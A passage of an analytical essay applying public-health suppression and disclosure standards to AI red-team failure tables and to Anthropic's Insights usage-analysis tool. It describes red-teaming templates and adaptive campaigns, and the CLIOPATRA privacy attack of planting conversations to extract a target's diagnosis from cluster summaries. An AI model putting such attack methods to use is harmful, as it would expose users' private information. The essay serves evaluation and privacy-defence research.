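4. If the width is between 5 and 30 points, publish the proportion only if the width is at most 130 per cent of the proportion itself.

If the proportion passes but the number of events is zero, a reviewer decides whether to publish it. Surveys with a complex design must meet further conditions, one of which applies the minimum of 30 to the effective sample size. This would matter for a red team whose prompts were close variants of each other. The calculations below treat every trial as independent.

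| Category (invented data) | Failures and trials | Rate | Exact 95% interval | Width in points | Width as a share of the rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 18 of 200 | 9.0% | 5.4–13.9% | 8.4 | 94% | Publish |
| Hate speech | 12 of 150 | 8.0% | 4.2–13.6% | 9.4 | 117% | Publish |
| Self-harm | 4 of 80 | 5.0% | 1.4–12.3% | 10.9 | 219% | Withhold |
| Cyberattack help | 3 of 42 | 7.1% | 1.5–19.5% | 18.0 | 252% | Withhold |
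| Privacy | 0 of 20 | 0.0% | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Withhold: under 30 trials |
| Biological weapons | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Withhold: under 30 trials |
| **Total** | **38 of 500** | **7.6%** | **5.4–10.3%** | **4.8** | **64%** | **Publish** |

Only two of the six categories, fraud and hate speech, can still be published, along with the total. Apart from the zero for privacy, these are the same rows that remained under a minimum of ten failures. The results match partly because, at failure rates of a few per cent, an interval no wider than 130 per cent of the rate requires about 10 or 11 failures. The fourth stage is therefore close to a minimum on failures. If the self-harm rate stayed at 5 per cent, the developer would need about 220 trials to publish it, not 80.

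Under the third stage, a developer can still publish a very low failure rate if it runs enough trials. Four failures in 200 trials would give an interval 4.5 points wide, and the developer could publish that rate, even though four failures in 80 trials isn't enough.

In the invented table, though, improvement still leads to results being suppressed. When fraud falls to 9 failures and hate speech to 6, as in the earlier rerun, the fraud interval is 6.3 points wide, which is 140 per cent of the new rate of 4.5 per cent. The hate speech interval is 7.0 points wide, or 176 per cent of its rate. Both intervals are narrower in percentage points than before, but both categories now fail the rule, so the developer could publish only the total.

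The result also depends on whether the developer reports harmful or harmless answers. The chatbot gave harmless answers to 95 per cent of the self-harm prompts. The interval for that figure is 10.9 points wide, the same as for the 5 per cent of harmful answers, but 10.9 is only about 12 per cent of 95, so the harmless share passes easily. The harmless share for requests for cyberattack help, 92.9 per cent, also passes. A developer could therefore publish four categories by reporting safe answers, but only two by reporting failures. Under the standard, if a proportion passes and its complement doesn't, the publisher should show the one that passes, with a footnote saying that the other may be unreliable. That seems sensible for a health survey that reports how many people have insurance, but in a red-team report it would let the developer print "95 per cent safe" and withhold the equivalent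 "5 per cent harmful".

The fourth stage causes both problems because it divides the interval's width by the failure rate. Relative precision matters to someone who wants to know whether one category fails twice as often as another. Many readers of a safety report will care at least as much about whether the failure rate could be as high as 10 or 20 per cent, and they need the upper limit to tell.

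### Two purposes in one database

CDC's WONDER database has used separate thresholds to protect confidentiality and to flag unreliable rates. *Underlying Cause of Death 1999-2020* hides counts from one to nine for confidentiality. If there are 10 to 19 deaths, it shows the count but marks the rate as "unreliable". The newer *Underlying Cause of Death by Single Race 2018-2024* used the same thresholds until February 2026, when it adopted the 160 per cent test and stopped displaying rates that fail it.

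Both databases include the years 2018 to 2020, so they can now treat the same deaths differently, such as a county's deaths from a particular cause in 2019.

| Deaths in the county | 1999–2020 database | 2018–2024 database |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Count and rate hidden for confidentiality | Count and rate hidden for confidentiality |
| 14 | Count shown, rate marked "unreliable" | Count and rate shown without a mark |
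| 25 | Count and rate shown | Count and rate shown |

A rate based on 14 deaths is no more precise in the newer database than in the older one, but the center now accepts less precision. For crude rates, which are deaths divided by population with no age adjustment, the new reliability test never suppresses anything, because the confidentiality rule already hides counts below ten and ten deaths are enough to pass the test. A user of the newer database could therefore easily conclude that there is only one rule, with one purpose.

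The treatment of infant deaths mixes the purposes further. For 10 to 19 deaths in the special infant age groups, both databases show the numbers of deaths and live births but not the rate. Their documentation lists this among the privacy constraints, but anyone can calculate the rate from those two numbers, so leaving it out can't protect a family. At most, the omission can discourage people from relying on the rate.

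If a publisher withholds a figure only because it is unreliable, it does no harm for readers to recover it by subtraction or division. A reader who works out "3 of 42" learns a true result and how small the test was. A developer who withholds the figure for cyberattack help as unreliable therefore has no reason to withhold a second category to prevent that calculation. The Oregon Health Authority nevertheless tells staff to check for backward calculation after either kind of suppression, and in general to hide the next smallest value as well. When reliability is the only concern, following that advice would mean withholding another figure, perhaps a reliable one, just to keep readers from calculating the first.

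Oregon's guidelines are more helpful on labelling. They require staff to state why a value is missing and supply separate wording for confidentiality, statistical unreliability and values withheld to prevent backward calculation. Without an explanation, some readers will guess the reason wrongly. CDC warns that a suppressed rate in its cancer tables isn't necessarily low. Readers of a red-team report might also suspect that the developer had removed an embarrassing result.

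Oregon also has an option between publishing and withholding. Its survey rule allows a figure for a subgroup with at least 30 respondents and three events, but requires a warning when the relative standard error is from 30 to just under 50 per cent. If the developer treated the trials as a survey sample, self-harm would appear with a warning because its relative standard error is 49 per cent. Cyberattack help, at 56 per cent, would not appear. After the improvement to the chatbot, fraud, hate speech and self-harm would all appear with warnings, whereas the national standard would remove all three.

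### Hide the figure or flag it?

Parker (2022), in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, a presentation to a conference of federal statisticians, set out the case on each side. There were three reasons to suppress imprecise estimates, at least in some publications:

- Some formats, such as infographics and social media posts, have no room for standard errors or other signs of imprecision.
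- The agency does not fully trust its readers, and their mistakes can reflect badly on it and on federal statistics.
- Users can calculate nearly all of the missing estimates from public data, and can get at the rest through a research centre, subject to a check for disclosure. People who do this may be better able to interpret what they find.

There were also three reasons not to:

- An estimate can be informative without being precise.
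- Data on small groups may never meet the usual standards, but people need the information to make decisions.
- The agency should trust its readers.

The first reason for suppression is also the main one in the published standards. Parker and colleagues explained in 2017 that many of the center's reports have no room for standard errors and intervals, so staff need a clear rule they can apply to large numbers of estimates. When staff review estimates one at a time, the American standard lets them publish an unreliable one with a footnote if readers can interpret it properly in context.

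A technical report on an AI system usually has room for two more columns in a table. The interval for cyberattack help, 1.5 to 19.5 per cent, takes up less space than an explanation of why the figure is missing. Lack of space is a valid reason to omit unstable figures from a launch announcement or a slide. It may also be a valid reason in a coloured grid of eleven harms by eleven attacks, where 121 intervals would be too hard to read. The developer could leave unstable figures out of the grid and put the full counts in an appendix.

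The concern that readers will misinterpret unstable figures is harder to dismiss. Some people will see 12.5 per cent beside biological weapons and 9 per cent beside fraud, and report that the chatbot is worst at refusing to help with weapons. Printing an interval won't stop all of them. But the concern about reputation applies differently to a company, because a developer has a stake in its own failure rates, whereas the center has little stake in whether a county's death rate is high or low. The center's exceptions also involve a clearance official as well as the analyst. A company that made such decisions alone would be tempted to judge its worst results unreliable. A developer that withholds figures should at least set the rule before seeing the results.

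The third reason depends on readers being able to calculate a withheld figure themselves. Anyone who disagrees with the center's judgement can usually download the records and do so. Readers can't do this if a developer publishes only its table and keeps the trial records, so the reason applies only to developers who release them.

The first reason against suppression applies directly to red-team results. Three failures in 42 trials are weak evidence about the exact failure rate, but they make a rate of 40 per cent very implausible and prove that the chatbot can fail. A reader deciding whether to test the chatbot further on cyberattacks would want to know both. Even trials with no failures can put an upper limit on the rate.

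The second reason is a little weaker for AI tests than for health data. A state can't add residents to a small ethnic group in order to measure their health, but a developer can often run more trials. That is a good argument for larger tests but a poor one for hiding the results of a small test already done, especially in categories where a shortage of qualified reviewers limits how many answers can be judged. Withholding those rows would also make the remaining results less representative.

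Whether to trust readers depends on who they are, and readers of a detailed safety report are presumably more likely to understand a confidence interval than readers of a social media post. They can also do more with raw counts than with a rate alone, such as combining them with another laboratory's results. For such a report, the stronger case is for printing the failures, trials and interval in every row, with a warning beside the four categories that fail the American standard.

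## Who could be identified from AI test results and usage data

A warning beside a figure can address its unreliability but can't protect anyone the figure exposes. Before a developer prints every row of a red-team table, it has to check whether readers could learn something about a person from it. The Washington State Department of Health applies its confidentiality rules only to data that contain confidential or potentially identifying information, and its definition of a breach is a usable test. A breach occurs when a publication lets readers identify someone and also reveals confidential information about them, meaning information they gave in a relationship of trust and did not expect anyone to disclose in a form that identifies them.

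A count of one does not guarantee either condition. The department accepts that reporting a single case of a disease in a county might not breach confidentiality if the agency gives no other detail. It lets staff publish a county's yearly count of one to nine events, provided they don't break it down further. But if the residents of a town know a child who is often in hospital, and a table shows that the town had only one child in hospital, who had HIV, they can infer that this child has HIV.

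Who could be identified from an AI company's tables depends on whether the tables count prompts that its staff wrote for a test, the people who typed or rated those prompts, or real users' conversations.

### Prompts written for a test

If the developer's staff wrote all 500 prompts in the invented table from a script, a reader who recovers the biological weapons row by subtraction learns that the chatbot gave one harmful answer in eight trials. That fact doesn't describe any person, and nobody gave it to the developer in confidence.

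A failure rate from a scripted test does identify a company, because the company's name is on the report. The company may find the figure embarrassing, but that is a poor reason to keep it confidential. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) takes this view of usage data from Anthropic's own chatbot. If a study shows that people use Claude in ways the company would prefer they didn't, the appendix calls this "a research result, not a privacy harm". The same reasoning applies at least as well to test results.

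Some scripted tests do involve real people. A prompt in the privacy category might ask for a named person's home address, and the answer might contain it. A developer might also copy prompts from real users' conversations, including their medical or financial details. In both cases, the danger comes from publishing the text rather than a count such as "0 of 20". Printing one prompt with a real name in it could harm that person even if the category had 2,000 trials, so a minimum count wouldn't help. The developer can prevent this by using invented names and removing personal details from anything it quotes.

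For purely scripted prompts, then, the confidentiality version of the transfer argument fails at its third premise, because publishing a small cell doesn't risk the same harm. The main exception is when the report identifies who wrote the prompts. If it thanks one biologist for writing all eight prompts about biological weapons, readers learn that this tester succeeded in one of her eight attempts.

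### The people who test and rate

Suppose 25 testers each ran 20 of the 500 trials, and the developer also breaks the results down by the tester's country. These figures are invented too.

| Tester's country (invented data) | Testers | Trials | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 12 | 240 | 17 |
| Kenya | 8 | 160 | 13 |
| Brazil | 4 | 80 | 6 |
| Iceland | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| **Total** | **25** | **500** | **38** |

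The Icelandic row meets a minimum of ten trials, but one person did all the work it describes. Anyone who knows that a particular Icelander took part, perhaps because she lists it on her CV, learns that she got a harmful answer twice in twenty attempts. To protect testers, the minimum has to apply to the number of testers rather than the number of trials. With a minimum of ten testers, the developer could publish the row for India and a merged row for the other three countries, which have 13 testers in total.

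The Washington State Department of Health's rules would also set the minimum at ten here. In a survey that gives every respondent equal weight, its staff must suppress cells with one to nine respondents. If a survey reaches at least 80 per cent of the people eligible for it, staff must treat the results as data on a whole population, and the minimum is again ten. The table above covers every tester, so a reader who knows that someone took part also knows that she is in the table. The department warns that the risk of identification may rise when readers know who took part in a survey.

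A tester's success rate may not be confidential. It is a not very sensitive fact about how she did a job, and the developer can ask whether she minds it being published. Asking 25 testers takes an afternoon, while a state can't ask every mother in its birth records. If the tester agrees, publishing her rate doesn't breach her trust, and no minimum count is needed.

Ratings can be more sensitive. Some testers judge answers as well as eliciting them, and a developer may want to know whether people of different religions, ages or sexual orientations find different answers offensive. If a report shows that all four Brazilian raters judged a joke about the Catholic Church harmless, a reader who knows one of them learns her opinion of the joke. This is called group disclosure, and a minimum count doesn't reliably prevent it.

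A 2004 manual from the National Center for Health Statistics, which the Washington State Department of Health quotes, addressed this problem with a rule that no single cell could contain all the observations in its row or column. The manual also required every row or column total to be at least five. The figures for the four Brazilians would break both rules. If there had been twelve of them, all in agreement, only the rule about single cells would have protected them.

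Weighting a developer's raters to match each country's population conceals how many people are behind a percentage. Washington State doesn't require suppression of weighted survey estimates when readers can't work out the number of respondents from them. But weighting can't conceal the raters' opinion if they all share it. If Iceland has one rater, the share of Icelandic raters who found an answer offensive is either 0 or 100 per cent, whatever her weight.

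The developer probably recruited the Icelandic tester to find out whether the chatbot is easier to misuse in Icelandic, and leaving out the Icelandic row would omit that result. Tabulating trials by the language of the prompt would make the row a result about the chatbot, but only if several people contributed to it. If she wrote every Icelandic prompt, the row for the language would contain the same 20 trials as the row for the country. The developer could instead ask her to translate some of the other testers' prompts, or recruit a second Icelandic speaker to write half of the Icelandic prompts, so that the row doesn't just record how one person performed.

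### How Anthropic Insights turns conversations into groups

Users whose conversations a company analyses are in a weaker position than testers, because they didn't sign up to be studied in a particular exercise and may have told the chatbot about an illness or a debt. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study such conversations without having people read them. The paper's automated check of 5,000 conversations rated about 10 per cent as containing private information, which it defines to include details that could identify a small group or organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

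Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps.

1. Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Some questions have set answers, such as a scale from 1 to 5. Others are open, such as what task the user is working on. Ordinary software handles simple items such as the number of messages.
2. Claude answers each open question in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other private details. A second model converts these sentences into lists of numbers, with similar sentences getting similar numbers, and a standard algorithm called k-means uses the numbers to sort the conversations into groups.
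3. The system drops groups that have too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. Claude reads a sample of the sentences in each remaining group and writes a name and description for it, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

In the trial, about 10 per cent of the 5,000 conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of Claude's summaries of them. The check found no private information in the group descriptions.

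The third step is a minimum-count rule, but its purpose differs slightly from that of the rule in a health table. A statistician decides in advance that a row will cover people aged 85 and over, so the label reveals nothing about the patients in it. In Insights, Claude writes the label after reading about the conversations, so the label could expose someone even if the reader never saw the group's size. Anthropic says the minimum is there to keep rare topics, which might be specific to individuals, from being revealed by accident.

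Whether a topic meets the minimum depends partly on chance. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, whereas a count of patients aged 85 and over stays the same however often the program runs. Suppose the minimum is 15 conversations and 20 in a sample are about the law on keeping bees. One run might put all 20 in one group, which would qualify, while another might split them into groups of 12 and 8, both too small. The system also merges some undersized groups, so the conversations might instead end up in a broader group about animals.

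A minimum count isn't enough to protect people if the main danger is in the descriptions of groups. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations, planted traceable strings such as made-up email addresses in many of them, and sorted the conversations into 54 groups. A program described each group by quoting from it. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had at least one in their description. When Mehta published only groups of at least 25 conversations and also masked anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string, no planted strings appeared.

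Mehta did not test the minimum and the masking separately, but the results suggest that the masking mattered more than the minimum. Only 32 groups met the minimum, and all 32 contained planted strings. If the groups were the same in both runs, at most two of the 32 could have been free of leaks before the masking, so a minimum of 25 alone would have left at least 30 leaking descriptions. Quoting users is an unusually careless way to describe a group, and Insights instructs Claude to paraphrase instead. Still, the experiment shows that a large group can have a revealing description.

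Mehta also points out that 25 conversations may come from fewer than 25 people. One user who returns to the same subject every day for a month could meet the minimum alone.

### Minimums for accounts and conversations

Insights avoids that problem by setting minimums for both accounts and conversations. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, included a task only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts involved it. The account minimum matters more for confidentiality, because 15 conversations by the same two people would still describe only two people. At five, it falls between the usual minimums of three and ten.

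One person can also control several accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that their tool exposed a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines. Whoever ran that network could have met a minimum of five accounts without anyone else's.

The minimum also affected what Handa and colleagues found. They matched a million conversations to a US government list of nearly 20,000 work tasks and calculated how many of each occupation's tasks people were using Claude for. About 36 per cent of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4 per cent in at least three quarters. But a task counted as used only if it had at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so a task with 40 conversations from four accounts would have counted as unused.

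Here the researchers counted withheld values as zeros instead of marking them with symbols, which makes AI use look less widespread than it was. A larger sample would put more tasks above the minimum, so the measured share could rise even if nobody changed how they used Claude. The researchers stated the limits they used, so a careful reader can allow for this. A developer that applied a privacy minimum to real conversations and then reported "no failures" in the small categories would make a worse version of the same mistake.

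Anthropic doesn't use these minimums when it searches for abuse. Tamkin and colleagues explain that a small number of authorised staff can then trace results back to individual accounts and take action against them. They also acknowledge that the tool is not useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A company that sets a minimum for publication can still examine smaller groups internally, and ignoring them would make little sense for safety work.

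### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced in August that three outside research groups had designed their own studies for the tool to run. A Stanford laboratory studied how people work with Claude, and an Oxford laboratory studied how they feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much time coding agents save. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford used ordinary chatbot conversations, while METR used sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

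*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stanford data as covering 249,834 conversations in 891 groups, based on 17 questions or measures. One of these, geography, produced 153 country groups. The researchers received descriptions of the groups, the number of conversations in each, and tables showing how the groups overlapped, but they never saw a conversation.

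Statistical agencies worry about details such as country. In its hospital data, Washington State lists county, state and country of residence among the indirect identifiers, which are facts that identify someone only in combination with others. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues had described Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography as one of its safeguards. The pilot's breakdown by country was useful to researchers, but it therefore also added a new way to narrow down who a user might be.

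The minimum matters more for overlaps between groups than for the country groups themselves. Shao and colleagues had 61 groups of high-stakes tasks, such as legal or financial work that is hard to undo. Crossing these groups with 153 countries gives 9,333 cells. About 34 per cent of conversations involved no task whose stakes Claude could assess, and 12 per cent of the rest were high-stakes, or roughly 19,800 conversations. If only those conversations went into the 61 groups, the average cell would hold about two. Insights applies its minimum number of users to these overlaps too, so it would have to withhold most of the table.

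The appendix does not give the pilot's minimums, so it is unclear how many cells would meet them. The minimums of 15 conversations and five accounts are from the 2025 study.

### The outside privacy audit

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave it to a team at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab and asked them to attack it. The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. Anthropic also gave them a list of harms it wanted to rule out, including linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person or small group, and exposing an organisation's private activity.

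Anthropic assumed a determined and competent outsider who would use anything available to the public, including the best AI models. An attack could succeed by narrowing a group down to a few real candidates, and how few would depend on the subject. In the company's example, identifying twenty people who might be the ones who like swimming is much less serious than identifying twenty who might be seeking advice on ending a relationship. This standard is sensible, but a single minimum count for every subject can't meet it, because a minimum strict enough for relationship advice will withhold harmless results about swimming.

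The Imperial team could not identify any user or find any violation of the threat model. They linked one group to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the group's description contained phrases distinctive of that project. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation and removed no groups as a result, since knowing that some users have a popular tool doesn't reveal who they are.

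Even so, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies, so that a tool would need extremely wide use before it could show up in this way. It also plans to change how Claude writes descriptions so that distinctive phrases are less likely to survive, and to run the Imperial team's method on future releases itself. The company calls the higher minimums the most effective of these measures. They should help with tools that only a few hundred people use. For a tool with a million users, only the description can identify it, although there is also less to protect.

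Outsiders cannot easily judge the plan without knowing the current minimum or the new one. Anthropic says it treats no part of the method as secret, and publishing both figures would be consistent with that. American health agencies publish their minimums, so anyone can check whether a table complies.

The audit is good evidence that this release was safe from an outsider who had only the published data and public information. The Imperial team tried real attacks, which is more convincing than an automated check that scores descriptions for private details. But the team examined finished results and did not try attacks that influence which conversations go into them. A later attack of that kind worked on the same kind of system.

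### Recovering a withheld count

Readers can sometimes work out an overlap that Insights has withheld. In Anthropic's example, 70 per cent of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 per cent show medium frustration, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. A health department would normally withhold another figure to prevent this calculation. Anthropic would treat the recovered count as a privacy harm only if it led to a harm such as exposing a fact about an identifiable person or small group.

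Anthropic's position seems right for this example. Readers learn that one user was very frustrated but can't tell which one. The single woman in the census example was exposed because a census covers everyone, so her neighbours knew she was in the table. A Claude user generally can't tell whether a sample of 250,000 included her own conversation, let alone someone else's. Withholding the figure for medium frustration as well would deprive researchers of a useful result without protecting anyone.

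The argument would be much weaker if someone could list the members of the group. Suppose the developer in the invented example had taken its eight prompts about biological weapons from eight employees of a small laboratory that was trying out the chatbot. An outside reader who recovered "1 of 8" by subtraction still couldn't name anyone, but the laboratory's director would learn that one of the eight had obtained a harmful answer, and might quickly find out who. The developer would then have a good reason to withhold that row, and a second row so that nobody could recover the first.

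Anthropic's pilot avoided most cases like this by excluding business accounts. Its privacy protection therefore came partly from the choice of whose data to use, which readers couldn't learn from a minimum count. A company that published results for each of its business customers couldn't claim the same protection, because an employer often knows exactly who had access.

### When an adversary supplies the rest of the group

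The one frustrated user would also lose her anonymity if somebody knew the other 99 conversations. The European handbook describes the same problem for a cell of 100 companies, 99 of which publish their turnover. In usage data, someone could know the other conversations because they wrote them. If a system requires 50 conversations in a group and an adversary wrote 49 of them, the group meets the minimum but contains only one genuine user's conversation.

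*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attack of this kind could extract private information. The researchers used a local copy of Clio, so no real users were at risk. They added artificial medical conversations as targets to 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI models. The adversary knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease. The researchers, not Anthropic, chose the minimum of 50.

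The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the target conversations when the summarising was done by Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its answers were almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed the system, the attack produced an answer for 17 per cent of targets, and every answer was correct.

The attack became less effective as the sample grew. In tests where the adversary knew five symptoms, the attack on the version with Claude models gave an answer for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. The pilot's samples were two and a half times larger than the largest of these samples, so the rate there might be lower still. But the answers for the 2 per cent were all correct, whereas guessing from the known facts alone would have been right about 53 per cent of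 the time. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy system has to protect every user, including unusual ones, and that a low average rate does not help the few users whose illness the attack reveals.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an adversary would have to plant conversations without knowing the right time or the researchers' questions. Enough of those conversations would then have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, end up in the same group, and get past automated and human review. When Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness, the company acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter restrictions on access.

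Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot makes the attack more plausible, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. They also doubt that the number of conversations required, possibly millions, is much of an obstacle, citing a claim that malicious actors already send conversations to Claude on that scale. They argue that a privacy audit is most informative when it assumes an adversary stronger than the most practical one.

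Anthropic's threat model omits a researcher who knows the study's design and also plants conversations or tips off a friend. It covers an outsider who plants conversations without knowing the study and, separately, a malicious researcher who tries to design a study that exposes users. In principle, a researcher could have planted conversations in the pilot, because the partnerships began in February 2026 and the conversations came from April and May. Anthropic could prevent this by drawing each sample from a period before the researchers proposed their study, though that would make it harder to study a new model.

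Random sampling is a stronger defence than the difficulty of planting conversations. An attack can succeed only if the target's own conversation is in the sample, however many conversations the adversary plants. If a study draws one conversation in a thousand, an attack on a particular conversation has at most a one in a thousand chance of success, which makes it a poor way to investigate a chosen person. Sampling offers less protection if the adversary has many possible targets and will settle for any of them, or if the target talks to Claude about the same illness every day.

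Raising the minimum, as Anthropic plans to do, would make the attack harder by requiring more conversations and perhaps more accounts. But planted conversations would still count toward the minimum unless the company could tell them from real ones. Annamalai and colleagues therefore want formal guarantees like those of differential privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues explained in 2024 are difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions. Adding random noise to the size of each group, as the Census Bureau did with its population counts, would be easier, but it wouldn't change the descriptions, from which the attack extracted diseases.

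## What counts as one unit in a red-team table

A minimum of 50 conversations did not protect anyone from an adversary who had written 49 of them. Reliability minimums have a similar weakness, because "10 trials" in a table could mean ten separate attempts or one attempt and nine rewordings of it, and the separate attempts carry more information.

### Answers, prompts, templates, campaigns and testers

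In the invented table, a trial is one prompt and its answer, and the row for cyberattack help has 42 of them. Suppose three testers wrote those prompts by filling in six templates. One template might begin "I'm a security researcher and I need to" and end with one of seven requests. Suppose also that the developer sampled five answers to each prompt, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. The developer could then describe the row as 210 answers, 42 prompts, 6 templates or 3 testers. Under a minimum of ten, the developer could publish the row if the rule counts answers or prompts, but would have to remove it if the rule counts templates or testers.

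Which unit is best depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to know how often users would receive harmful output needs a count of answers. A count of templates is better for judging whether the chatbot resists many different ways of asking, and a count of testers for judging whether the results depend on one unusually skilled person. (Protecting the testers' privacy also requires a count of testers.)

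Many red teams run adaptive campaigns, in which the tester uses each answer to write the next prompt instead of working from a fixed list. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts. To run a second trial, the red team has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these statistics in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

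One campaign can still provide as much evidence as a great many prompts. Kaur describes a campaign that would succeed 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one. If the campaign fails, that is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 harmless answers to prompts from a fixed list, where an unsafe model would answer harmfully once in a thousand prompts and a safe one half as often. The figures are illustrative, but they show how much stricter a minimum of ten campaigns would be than a minimum of ten prompts.

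The unit can also be a person who uses the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. A ten-participant minimum could suppress both groups' results, even though each trial took far more work than typing a prompt.

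### Several records from one firm

Business statisticians have the same problem when several records come from one firm. Suppose a wage table has a cell of twelve employees, all from the same factory. The cell meets a ten-employee minimum, but its average reveals what that factory pays. The average is also a poor guide to wages elsewhere, because the twelve share an employer and probably a pay scale. Cells like this were part of the case for a higher minimum at the ONS laboratory in Britain, and the US Census Bureau's three-household requirement guards against a similar problem.

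Red-team data can have the same structure. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early study of the method, came with a public dataset of 38,961 attacks and counts each attack separately. Anthropic explains in its description of the data that each attack carries an arbitrary identifier for the tester and that one tester can produce many attacks. Researchers can therefore check whether a category with 50 attacks had 50 testers or two.

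The categories in that dataset complicate the count further. Reviewers gave each attack in a random sample of 1,000 up to six short descriptive tags. A single attack could therefore appear in six categories, and the category counts could add up to much more than 1,000.

A statistician can count firms when checking confidentiality, but that count understates the reliability of a wage estimate, because twelve colleagues with different jobs provide more information about wages than one of them would. Likewise, the 42 cyberattack prompts provide less information than 42 independent trials but probably more than six.

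### The design effect

Survey statisticians estimate where between those two numbers the answer lies with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of trials in a family, such as the prompts from one template, and ρ (rho) is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how similar results within a family are. If ρ is 0, two prompts from the same template are no more likely to give the same result than two from different templates, and if it is 1, all prompts from a template give the same result. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

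The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If each result has variance σ², the total of *m* independent results has variance *m*σ². If every pair of results has correlation ρ, each result also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the other *m* − 1, which adds *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². The variance of the total is therefore *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], and the part in brackets is the design effect.

For the cyberattack row, with six templates of seven prompts and a ρ of 0.3:

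design effect = 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.8

effective sample size = 42 ÷ 2.8 = 15

At this row's failure rate of 7.1 per cent, a ρ of 0.3 means that if one prompt from a template draws a harmful answer, each of the other six has a 35 per cent chance of doing so. The relative standard error rises from 56 to 93 per cent, so the typical random error is nearly as large as the rate.

| ρ (42 prompts from six templates, invented data) | Design effect | Effective sample size |
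|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 42 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 6 |

The cyberattack row's effective sample size would fall below the American standard's minimum of 30 if ρ were more than about 0.07, and below ten if ρ were more than about 0.53.

Writing more variants of the same six templates wouldn't help much. With a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size can't exceed 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20, even with a thousand variants of each. If the developer instead wrote 21 templates and used each one twice, the 42 prompts would be equivalent to about 32 independent trials.

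All this assumes that readers want to use the six templates as a sample to draw conclusions about cyberattack requests in general. If a developer only wants to know how a new version of the chatbot handles these six templates, more variants of each are useful.

The developer also needs a value for ρ, and three failures are too few to estimate it well. A standard analysis-of-variance estimate would be 0.33 if all three came from one template and slightly below zero if they came from three different ones. Kaur would accept an upper bound instead of an estimate. Printing the number of failures for each template would probably be more useful, since readers who see "three failures, all from one template" also learn where the weakness is.

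The effective sample size is only an approximation, and Kaur warns against using it to calculate the exact confidence interval, which requires whole-number counts from independent trials. In the cyberattack row, 7.1 per cent of 15 trials would be 1.07 failures. Kaur recommends calculating the exact interval from the original counts, 3 and 42, and adding a second interval from a model that allows for the correlation. The beta-binomial model, for example, gives each family its own failure rate.

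### Four of 328 prompts

Several answers to the same prompt also form a family. Readers lose information when a developer counts one unit in the numerator and runs the test on another. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot, is an example. Kaur recounts that Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and found four cases in which its response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all.

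The rate per prompt is 4 in 328, or 1.2 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. Kaur points out that claims about deployment need this rate, since users receive responses.

How much the missing number matters depends on the rule for combining five responses into one verdict. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2 to 1.2 per cent of all responses. If flagging took three, the four flagged prompts had at least 12 harmful responses, and each of the other 324 could have had up to two, so the total could be anywhere from 12 to 668, or 0.7 to 41 per cent. The top of that range is very unlikely for a model trained to refuse, but the published counts don't rule it out.

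Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give 0.24 per cent, which is correct only if each flagged prompt had exactly one harmful response and no other prompt had any. That figure is too low because, according to the card, the prompt in one of the four cases had disrupted about half of the sampled responses.

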